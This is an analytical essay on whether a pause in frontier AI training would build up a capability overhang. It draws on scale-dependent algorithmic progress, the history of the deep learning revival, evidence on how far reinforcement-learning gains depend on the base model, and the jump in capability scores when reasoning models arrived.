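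Cunningham and colleagues put progress at about 1.5-fold a year in small training runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Suppose the invented company's methods also improve 1.5-fold a year when its runs stay the same size, and by the usual 2.5-fold only when they grow. The company uses each new method as soon as it can, under a two-year cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | Methods help equally at every size | Part of the gain needs larger runs |
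|---|---|---|
| Score when the cap ends | 108 | 103.5 |
| Jump with 16 times the compute | 12 points | 16.5 points |
| Score after the jump | 120 | 120 |

Scale-dependence makes the cap more effective while it lasts, but also makes the restart sharper. The extra 4.5 points come from methods that the company already has but can't fully benefit from under the cap. Similarly, neural-network methods were decades old when graphics chips made them useful. Without new chips, the company would not get these points when the cap ended.

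Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise argues that a fixed cap on training runs should hold back capability for longer than earlier estimates of algorithmic progress suggested, which reduces the need to ban research as well. It also argues that a plan that lets runs keep growing while trying to suppress new methods will probably fail, because larger runs make good methods easier to spot. For example, if nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. If a pause delays a method's discovery, the method could also have a bigger effect once found.

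### Finding a method and proving it

The Chinchilla scaling laws show why findings from small experiments may be unreliable. An earlier team at OpenAI had derived a rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text, partly from experiments that were too small. Its rule and the more accurate Chinchilla rule give similar results in the range the team tested, but they diverge in larger runs. Establishing the Chinchilla rule took about 10²³ FLOP, more than 2,000 times the compute used for the original Transformer paper.

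Small tests can also mislead researchers about how a method will work in large runs. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering training text helps small models but makes large ones worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may hurt in small runs and help in large ones. If so, researchers who can run only small tests would discard them.

So the studies conflict less than they seem to. Barnett mostly measures what it took to find a method and show that it could work. A developer about to spend months on a huge run also wants to know that the method will work at that scale.

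Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute, using staff numbers, wages and chip prices at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all research compute alike, labour could easily replace it, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (above 1, one can largely stand in for the other). When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models the compute would allow, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra large experiments.

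Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is right. They had only 27 data points, and they had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They warn that the second result could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over the years.

A cap on run size would make tests at the permitted size more plentiful. The invented company's experimental chips can run three tests of 10²⁶ FLOP at once when the pause begins, and 56 after two years of normal purchases. It could test its methods thoroughly at that size, and would then have to extrapolate only 16-fold to its first run after the restart. In the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Such a method would become about 2.5 times more valuable across the 16-fold jump, or 4 points on the company's scale. That could surprise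 safety testers, but researchers who had tried the method at several sizes would have seen the trend.

After a long pause, a company would have to extrapolate much further. If compute kept growing fourfold a year during a five-year pause, the first run afterward could be about 1,000 times as large as anything the company had tested.

### AI agents doing the research

In 2026, AI agents began to run many of the cheap experiments. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a simple system by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent edits a training program, evaluates the result, and keeps or discards the change. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents looked for better ways to train language models with fewer than 100 million parameters in 20 minutes. *Athanor* (2026) reports that agents carried out research on later-stage training from start to finish for about $12,000. A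 cap on frontier runs wouldn't affect any of these experiments.

The list of promising methods could therefore grow quickly during a pause, though perhaps not as quickly as the number of experiments. In the *Athanor* project, the clearest limit was that the agents' ideas weren't diverse enough, so running more copies of the same agent may mostly produce the same ideas.

Improvements that AI agents find in small experiments may also fail to carry over to larger ones. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tested about a hundred changes to an image-recognition network. The resulting network did well on small benchmarks but fell short of the best existing designs on ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of images. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had ruled out a standard component that might have helped.

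*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) argues that with such agents, compute, rather than researchers' time, will limit discovery. If so, the chips that arrive during a pause become more valuable for research, and a freeze on chips would slow research more. Running the agents also takes chips. OpenAI said in a July 2026 announcement, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

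### Testing small-run methods in large runs

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. They also suggest cheaper versions, in which a company could use AI agents in place of people, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The results would show the extent to which compute limits discovery, but not whether methods from small runs work in large ones.

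A developer could test that by having a team spend six months looking for better methods without any run above 10²³ FLOP. The team would then predict how much each method would help in larger runs, and a second team would check the predictions at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The second team should also test some methods that the first team rejected, and test the best methods together, since their gains may overlap. Ten tests at 10²⁵ FLOP would take as much compute as the invented company's largest run. A real developer could probably learn much of the answer from its own records by comparing how past methods did in small tests and in the final model.

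If most of the predictions held up, a developer could safely put two years of small-run discoveries into its first large run after a pause. If many failed, it would have to spend months after the restart finding out which discoveries to keep, or risk wasting the run.

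## Did the deep learning revival release stored inputs?

From the mid-1990s until about 2012, most AI researchers ignored neural networks. During this AI winter, the field's term for a period when interest and funding dry up, chips kept getting faster and people filled the web with photographs. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, dominated AI research. Hardware had kept improving before this revival, as in the overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described in 2010, but their overhang also involves a missing idea. The main ideas behind AlexNet were more than twenty years old, so something else must have held them back.

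### What accumulated

Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, starts from the network's error on an example and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer parameters than a network with separate ones for each position. Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, combined the two to read handwriting. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, his system at one point read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. But neural networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved to other methods.

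The dates below come from that history and from Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*.

| Input | Available from | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1963, popular after 1986 | Training networks with several layers |
| Convolutional networks | 1982, with backpropagation from 1989 | Recognising patterns such as handwriting |
| Graphics chips (GPUs) | 1970s, Nvidia's first in 1999 | Video games and animation |
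| CUDA, software for running other programs on Nvidia's GPUs | 2006 | Scientific computing |
| ImageNet, 14 million labelled photographs | 2009 | Training and testing image recognition |

When Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton, began ImageNet in 2007, the photographs were already online, but people had to check what each one showed before it could be used for training. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take undergraduates more than 18 years. They finished in two years by hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a market for small online tasks that had opened a couple of years earlier.

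Much of the computing power that accumulated was also poorly suited to training neural networks. Hooker notes that ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, and many of these multiplications can happen at once. An ordinary processor runs its instructions largely one after another and spends much of its time waiting for memory. A GPU has hundreds of small units that work in parallel, because a game has to draw many parts of the screen at once.

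Several groups built parallel computers for AI in the 1980s and 1990s. Most were suited to programs that reason by logical rules, then the fashionable approach, and none sold enough to pay for its development. Hooker calls this a hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good.

Digitised text had also accumulated, but AlexNet, an image classifier, did not use it. Second Thoughts counts text among the stored inputs behind the boom that followed ChatGPT a decade later. So even if the revival released a surplus, it did not release all the stored inputs at once.

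### Old methods on new chips

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, wanted to train a network with 100 million parameters, when comparable networks in then-recent papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. They used a GTX 280, a desktop graphics card with 240 small processing units, and trained large networks up to 70 times as fast as with an ordinary dual-core processor. Training the 100-million-parameter network took about a day instead of several weeks.

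The chips were cheap and already on sale, but the researchers had to write new programs to use them well, because moving numbers from the computer's main memory to the card took far longer than calculating with them. Multiplying two grids of a million numbers each took 20 milliseconds, and the calculation accounted for only 0.5% of that time. So the researchers kept all the parameters on the card and moved the training examples over in large batches.

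A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested whether ordinary backpropagation, the old training method, could train networks with many layers if given more time. It was known to struggle with such networks because the correction signal shrinks exponentially as it passes back through the layers. They chose the plainest kind of network, without convolutions or the preparatory training then in fashion. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and slightly distorted the 60,000 training images in every round to create new examples.

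The best single network built by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues had 12 million parameters and misclassified 35 of 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method. Training took almost five days on a GTX 280 graphics card, which ran the network 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The team then cut the errors to 31 by combining several networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011).

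The improvement was small, but the training time helps to date the overhang. Without the GPU, the same run would have taken roughly six months. According to the 2010 paper, processors more than a decade earlier were at least 20 times slower, so the run would have taken about ten years then. For much of the winter, researchers with ordinary processors could not have done this experiment even if they had believed in neural networks. Some groups trained networks on GPUs from about 2005, but until 2007 they had to rewrite every calculation as graphics operations, and their speed gains were modest.

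### AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a convolutional network trained at the University of Toronto on far more images than its predecessors. The training set had 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The network had eight layers and 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as a document-reading network LeCun described in 1998. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with 3 gigabytes of memory.

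In the ImageNet contest, an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. In 2012, a variant of AlexNet was wrong on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Some of AlexNet's methods were recent. Its neurons used rectified linear units, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. This made training several times faster than the usual functions did. Dropout switched off a random half of the neurons in certain layers for each example, which helped to stop the network from memorising the training images. Krizhevsky and his co-authors nevertheless thought they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

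### How abrupt the change was

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares AlexNet with the best entries from the two previous contests and measures its improvement in years of progress at the earlier rate. The improvement was three years when measured by error rate. Cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so AI Impacts also uses two measures that give more weight to improvements at low error rates. The improvement was four years by the logarithm of the error rate and six by its reciprocal. All three figures are well below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses for a large discontinuity.

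These estimates are weak because the contest began only in 2010. The pace before AlexNet is measured from a single interval, 2010 to 2011, when the winning result barely improved. A better result in 2011 would have made AlexNet's gain look much less sudden. The earlier results also came from methods other than neural networks. Nobody can calculate s, the share of lost progress that came back, because nobody knows how good neural networks would have been by 2012 if more people had worked on them.

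Progress stayed fast after the contest. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the error rate of the better human annotator as 5.1%, and neural networks beat that by 2015. So the networks' error rate fell by at least two-thirds in three years. Stored inputs did not account for all of this improvement, since researchers were also designing deeper networks.

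Speech recognition began to change before image recognition did. Hinton's group used CUDA to train a speech-recognition network in 2009. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found that leading speech researchers had come to favour deep learning before AlexNet won. They also list earlier networks that were as large as AlexNet, about as deep, or trained on GPUs. They therefore place the start of the deep learning era around 2010.

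Sevilla and colleagues also estimated the training compute of more than 100 important AI systems from 1952 to 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly keeping pace with improvements in chips. Afterwards it doubled about every 5.7 months, excluding a few exceptionally large systems. Growth became faster at the transition, but they found no sudden jump in the amount of compute used. Because they had only 19 systems from before 2010, they could easily have missed a small jump, but a very large one should have been visible.

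The switch to GPUs can account for only the first few years of the faster growth. Raina and colleagues reported a gain of at most 70-fold, or about six doublings. That covers about three years of growth at the new rate, or four if chips also keep improving at the old rate. Over the 12 years to 2022, doubling every 5.7 months multiplies training compute about 40 million times, compared with about 100 times at the old rate. Most of the extra growth had to come from buying more chips and running them for longer.

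The data do show a jump, but not until late 2015, when companies began to train systems such as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, with roughly a hundred times the compute of ordinary systems. Even on the new trend, that much growth would take more than three years. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the jump to larger corporate budgets, although they aren't confident that these systems form a separate group. One estimate puts the cost of AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, at $35 million. If a stored input was suddenly released in 2015, it was large companies' money, which they spent only after smaller projects had shown that neural networks worked.

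### A surplus or missing pieces

One reading of this history is that everything important had been available for years. Backpropagation and convolutional networks were old, gamers had been buying GPUs since 1999, and Cireşan and colleagues set a record with methods they called ancient. Understanding AI finds that, apart from size, AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s.

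The other reading is that essential pieces were still missing. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that 1980s computers were too slow for learning in many layers and that there was too little labelled data. LeCun could not have bought a chip like the GTX 580 in the early 1990s, and collecting a million labelled photographs would have been very expensive before web search and Mechanical Turk.

Deep networks didn't always need better starting values for their parameters, which are sometimes listed among the missing pieces. Many researchers had concluded that a deep network couldn't learn from random starting values, but this was at least partly mistaken, because Cireşan and colleagues drew theirs at random from a simple range and still beat the record. Newer techniques did matter for AlexNet. Without rectified linear units, its five or six days of training would have taken weeks, and its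 makers say they couldn't have experimented with such large networks. But that speedup of a few times is much smaller than the 40-fold or 70-fold gain from graphics chips.

Dating the overhang reconciles the two readings. In 1995 there was hardly any, because researchers could not have built AlexNet within a few years even if opinion had changed. By 2007 there was a modest overhang for small tasks such as reading digits, since researchers could program GPUs without recasting their work as graphics operations. Image recognition on AlexNet's scale became possible in about 2009, when ImageNet was finished. Although the ideas were decades old when AlexNet appeared, the complete set of inputs had been available for only about three years. A jump worth three to six years of earlier progress is about what one would expect from such a recent surplus, but the trend is too short for the match to be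 strong evidence.

Disbelief in neural networks probably accounts for much of those last three years. Eleven teams entered the first ImageNet contest, but no entrant used a deep neural network until Hinton's team did in 2012. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks, and the reviewers thought it therefore taught nothing about how to design a vision system. A few people who disagreed could end the stall with two graphics cards because no law or agreement prevented them.

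Hooker gives another example of how much efficiency had gone unused. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Google's experiment also suggests that a rich enough company could have made up for unsuitable chips, perhaps some years earlier, by buying a great many of them, but few people saw a reason to spend that much before AlexNet.

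### Chips that gamers paid for

The AI winter did not slow the supply of GPUs, because gamers paid for them. A pause that stopped AI developers from buying chips would slow it, so in that respect a hardware overhang would build up less easily now than it did before the deep learning revival.

Training runs also had far more room to grow in 2012 than in 2025. A run a hundred times as large as AlexNet's would have needed 200 GPUs, and factories were making millions. At the start of 2025, OpenAI did not have enough chips for a run a hundred times as large as GPT-4's. Reassigning its chips after a pause could give a developer a larger run, but not ten years of growth like that which followed AlexNet.

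However, the field is much larger now than it was in 2009, so the first jump after a pause could come sooner than the one after the winter did, even if the fast growth that followed were much shorter. Only a few laboratories were working on deep networks in 2009, and it took them years to convince everyone else. After a modern pause, thousands of engineers would already know how to train large models and would not need convincing.

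Whether the stored chips suit the method also depends on how the stall ends. After a pause, developers would probably resume with much the same methods, which would run well on their existing chips. If capability had stalled because a method was missing, the new method might run badly on those chips. Hooker cites capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. When she wrote in 2020, a new generation of chips typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so a method that needed different chips would start slowly even if developers had a large stock of old ones.

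## How far do gains from reinforcement learning depend on the pretrained model?

A trained base model can be a stored input, as chips, labelled photographs and old ideas were before 2012. Developers can keep it at almost no cost, and if it has abilities that no one has yet brought out, a better method of further training will raise capability without another large pretraining run. Reinforcement learning on reasoning seems to have been such a method. The amount of stored ability depends on whether reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining or adds new ones.

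### The training loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from its base model. The company collected questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. It then repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program checks every answer and gives it a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
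3. The software compares each reward with the average for the same question.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the better-than-average answers more probable and the others less probable.

The size of the push in step 4 depends on a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 2 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each right answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. The updated model then writes the next batch of answers, and the process repeats.

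DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of training, in which the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not show it any worked solutions during this training. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

### Why the loop needs some successes

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question about how to answer it correctly. The table compares two models on DeepSeek's schedule, assuming each model's success rate is the same on every question.

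| | Succeeds 10% of the time | Succeeds once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one right answer in 16 | 81% | 0.0016% |
| Questions with a right answer | 26 of 32 in every round | one in about 2,000 rounds |
| Right answers in 10,400 rounds, if the rate never rises | 530,000 | 5 |

The first model improves quickly, which gives it more successes to learn from. The second would finish the run with about five right answers, probably to five different questions, and would hardly improve.

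A real experiment closely resembles the 10% case. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The model initially got 9.2% of answers exactly right, and training raised this to 27–31% on average and 35% in the best run. Rewarding only exact answers worked worst, and partial credit for nearly right answers worked better even when the test counted only exact ones.

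Partial credit can also help when a model almost never succeeds. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model had to write code that a program could prove correct, and its average reward before training was only 0.022. The researchers gave some reward to code that compiled but failed the proof, so the model could learn from some of its failed attempts. The paper cautions that higher rewards do not by themselves show the model had become better at writing provably correct code.

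For reinforcement learning to help, a model's mistakes also need to vary between attempts. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a model on 1,200 worked solutions, which raised its score on a hard set of problems to 0.785. Reinforcement learning after that added almost nothing. The model made most of its remaining mistakes in the same way at every attempt, so all the answers in a group probably often got the same reward. Without the worked solutions, 15 rounds of reinforcement learning raised the score only from 0.311 to 0.314, but that trial was too short to show what a long run would do.

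In some fields, reinforcement learning works without a pretrained model. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself, without any human games. A program that plays an equally strong copy of itself wins about half the time, however weak it is, so it always has successes to learn from. A hard mathematics problem does not get easier to match a weak model, so the model may never solve it and have no successes to learn from.

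### Counting what a model can solve

Researchers who want to know whether training has added new abilities usually compare models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is the ordinary score. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p at each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, 128 attempts will almost certainly include a right answer. The chance of getting at least one right answer falls to about 0.013% if the model's chance on each attempt is one in a million.

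Suppose a test has 100 problems. A base model solves each of 80 problems in 5% of its attempts and can't solve the other 20. After reinforcement learning, the model solves each of 60 problems in 70% of its attempts and can't solve the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 42% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 28 | 61% | 60% |
| 128 | 80% | 60% |

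The trained model solves ten times as many problems on the first attempt, but with 28 or more attempts the base model solves more of the test. Training made the model far more reliable, but the model also lost the ability to solve 20 problems that it could occasionally solve before.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt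 from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

The base models might have been guessing, since flawed reasoning can still produce the right number. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved. On one benchmark, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and it had at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The results for coding were similar, and guessing is very unlikely to produce code that passes a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve.

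The gains are still real. A user who asks a question once wants the model that is right 42% of the time, and wouldn't know which of 128 answers to believe without a way to check them. But where a program can check the answers, as with proofs and some code, a patient user could already get much of the same ability from the base model by paying for more attempts.

In these small models, training also brought out only part of the base model's ability. Yue and colleagues tried six versions of the training loop on a set of mathematics problems, and the base model's pass@256 stayed more than 40 points above the pass@1 of every trained model. That gap is a rough measure of the remaining ability, since some of it may reflect lucky guesses and some may be impossible to recover.

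### Whether longer training adds new solutions

Liu and colleagues replied later in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), reporting that much longer training does expand the set of problems a model can solve. The improvements they stressed included artificial reasoning tasks on which the starting models did badly. This is a reasonable challenge to Yue and colleagues, because a short training run may improve existing abilities but end before the model develops new ones.

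*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) tested a later version, ProRL v2, along with 19 other released models trained with reinforcement learning, and compared each with the model it had started from. The starting models could already reason at length, partly because they had been trained on solutions from stronger models, so the comparison shows what further reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model rather than to a plain base model.

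Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts. The first is finishing within the token limit, because a model that reaches the limit before answering scores zero. The second is reliability, or how often a finished answer is right. The third is reach, which is the number of problems the trained model solved that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the number that only the starting model solved.

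Almost all the gains came from finishing answers within the token limit and from solving problems more reliably. Solving problems that the pretrained model could not solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only about five were confirmed when the models tried again or someone read the solutions. At the token limit used in ProRL v2's training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing in time.

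This weakens the claim for ProRL but doesn't refute it. Yang did not test the artificial tasks that partly support the claim. Yang also defines reach strictly, leaving out problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens in some attempts. If those counted as unsolved, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points. The study is one person's preprint, and its largest model has 32 billion parameters. Leading companies train much larger models on longer tasks, where a model can try something, see the result and try again. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that such training might take a model beyond what its base model can do.

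### The edge of competence

The disagreement is hard to settle with released models because outsiders rarely know what was in the pretraining text, and a method that seems new may have been in that text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. They controlled the number of arithmetic operations in each problem and counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct.

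In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then improved pass@1 on problems of that length but left pass@128 unchanged, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model usually failed but sometimes solved. Zhang and colleagues call this range the edge of competence. Training on much easier or much harder problems didn't work as well.

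Reinforcement learning can bring a problem within a model's reach by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰), which is too rare for reinforcement learning to get started. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), which is often enough for reinforcement learning to work well.

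However, reinforcement learning can't teach a model to combine steps it has never learned. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often a particular setting for the word problems appeared in pretraining. When it made up 0.1% of the text or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting. When simple examples of it made up 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

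Zhang and colleagues say this reconciles the two sides. Pretraining covers tests such as school mathematics well, so reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability there. Tasks just outside that coverage leave room for new solutions. The explanation is convincing for their models, which had 100 million parameters and saw only one kind of problem. Nobody can yet determine so precisely where pretraining coverage ends in real-world models.

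### Habits that make training work

Two base models of the same size can contain very different amounts of usable ability. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

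Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. After Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained Llama on example solutions that showed these habits, reinforcement learning raised it to Qwen's level or above. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, so the gain came from the habits and didn't depend on correct answers. Examples filled with meaningless tokens didn't help, which rules out extra length as the explanation. Pretraining Llama further on mathematical text chosen for these habits also closed the gap.

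So a failed attempt at reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a base model has no untapped ability. 30% would have looked like Llama's limit until someone found an easy way to draw out more. If the same is true of larger models, a small discovery during a stall could unlock a lot of ability at once, with little warning to outsiders.

### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also train a model on solutions written by a stronger one, which is called distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* compares distillation with reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It reports that the distilled model did better and that reinforcement learning took far more computation. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model beat its base model however many attempts both were given, so distillation had widened the range of problems it could solve.

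Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. After a pause, companies behind the leader could instead distill some of the leader's gains into smaller models they already have.

### A stored base model during a stall

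In the peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". They think drawing it out requires hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. A base model stored during a pause is therefore most useful for later training in fields such as mathematics and coding, where these requirements can be met. Training it for work that nobody can check quickly would be much harder.

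Suppose the invented company stops training larger base models but continues with reinforcement learning. Its current base model has 24 points of untapped ability, and each year the company brings out two-thirds of what remains.

| Years since pretraining stalled | Score on the old path | Score with the old base model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 116 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 |
| 3 | 130 | 123 |

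In the first year, progress is faster than before the stall, and someone looking only at the scores might conclude that pretraining no longer mattered. By the third year, the company is well behind its earlier trend, and its score can never pass 124 without a better base model. The numbers are invented, but the curve would have this shape whenever reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already has rather than creating new ones.

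The real limit is probably not fixed at 124, because training on problems at the edge of a model's competence can help it solve harder ones. Developers can also add missing basics through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses text closer to the target tasks. With the same total compute, Zhang and colleagues found that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on their hardest problems. In their second experiment, 1% of the pretraining text was only about 100 million tokens. Filling a gap in an old base model may therefore cost much less than training a new one, provided developers know what is missing.

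The effect of a pause on this store depends on which kinds of training the pause covers. If a law restricts only pretraining, companies will use up much of the store during the pause. The restart would then depend more on new base models, although companies would also have better training problems and checkers to use on them. If the law also restricts reinforcement learning, the 24 points stay in reserve. A company could begin to gain them on the first day after the pause, since the base model is already finished. Generating answers for reinforcement learning is a form of inference, so the company could do that part of the training on chips that had been serving customers.

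Developers could estimate the reserve before a pause begins. They would give the base model a few hundred attempts at each of a set of tasks with reliable checkers, including dangerous ones such as breaking into a test network, and compare the results with the released model's first attempts. Further training could soon make the model reliable at tasks that the base model solves once in 200 attempts. The estimate would miss tasks that are slightly too hard for the base model, so testers should also measure the separate steps of longer tasks. A model that completes each step of a long attack half the time may almost never complete the whole attack, yet be fairly close to doing it reliably.

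## How abrupt was the arrival of reasoning models?

In September 2024, OpenAI released two early versions of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. It did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on mathematics and science tests. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to a new method rather than much more training compute. That method could be the missing idea in an overhang of the kind Shulman and Sandberg described. If so, capability should have stalled before o1, and much of the later improvement should have come at once.

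### The record on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The table uses Epoch AI's data from September 2026, plus its later score for GPT-6 Astra.

| Stretch | Record score | Length | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 126.2 to 130.0 | 15 months | 3 |
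| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 (December 2024) | 130.0 to 142.7 | 6 months | 26 |
| o1 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 142.7 to about 167 | 21 months | 14 |

An earlier edition of the index gives GPT-4 125.8, which hardly changes the first rate.

The apparent jump in the middle row is a rate over a short period, and such rates depend heavily on where the period starts and ends. Epoch AI instead fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the non-reasoning models before them. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. On 12 September 2024, when the first versions of o1 came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher, a step equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

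If the old line had continued to September 2026, it would have reached about 145, while the reasoning line reached about 165. The initial step accounts for about a quarter of that 20-point difference, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

The step is also hard to see in the first releases. The better of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6, within the range of about 127 to 138 that the old trend predicted for the next record. The full o1 in December was clearly above that range. It was 16 months ahead of the old line, or almost four years ahead if the old rate was the 3 points a year in the table. AlexNet was three to six years ahead of its trend, so o1 was probably the smaller surprise, but both comparisons depend on a poorly known earlier rate.

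### What the index leaves out

A one-point gain on the index can represent different amounts of improvement at different parts of the scale. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its statistical model determines the distances between the other scores. *General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI, compares this to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. Stretching part of the scale could change how much progress appears to have sped up, but it would not remove a sudden jump.

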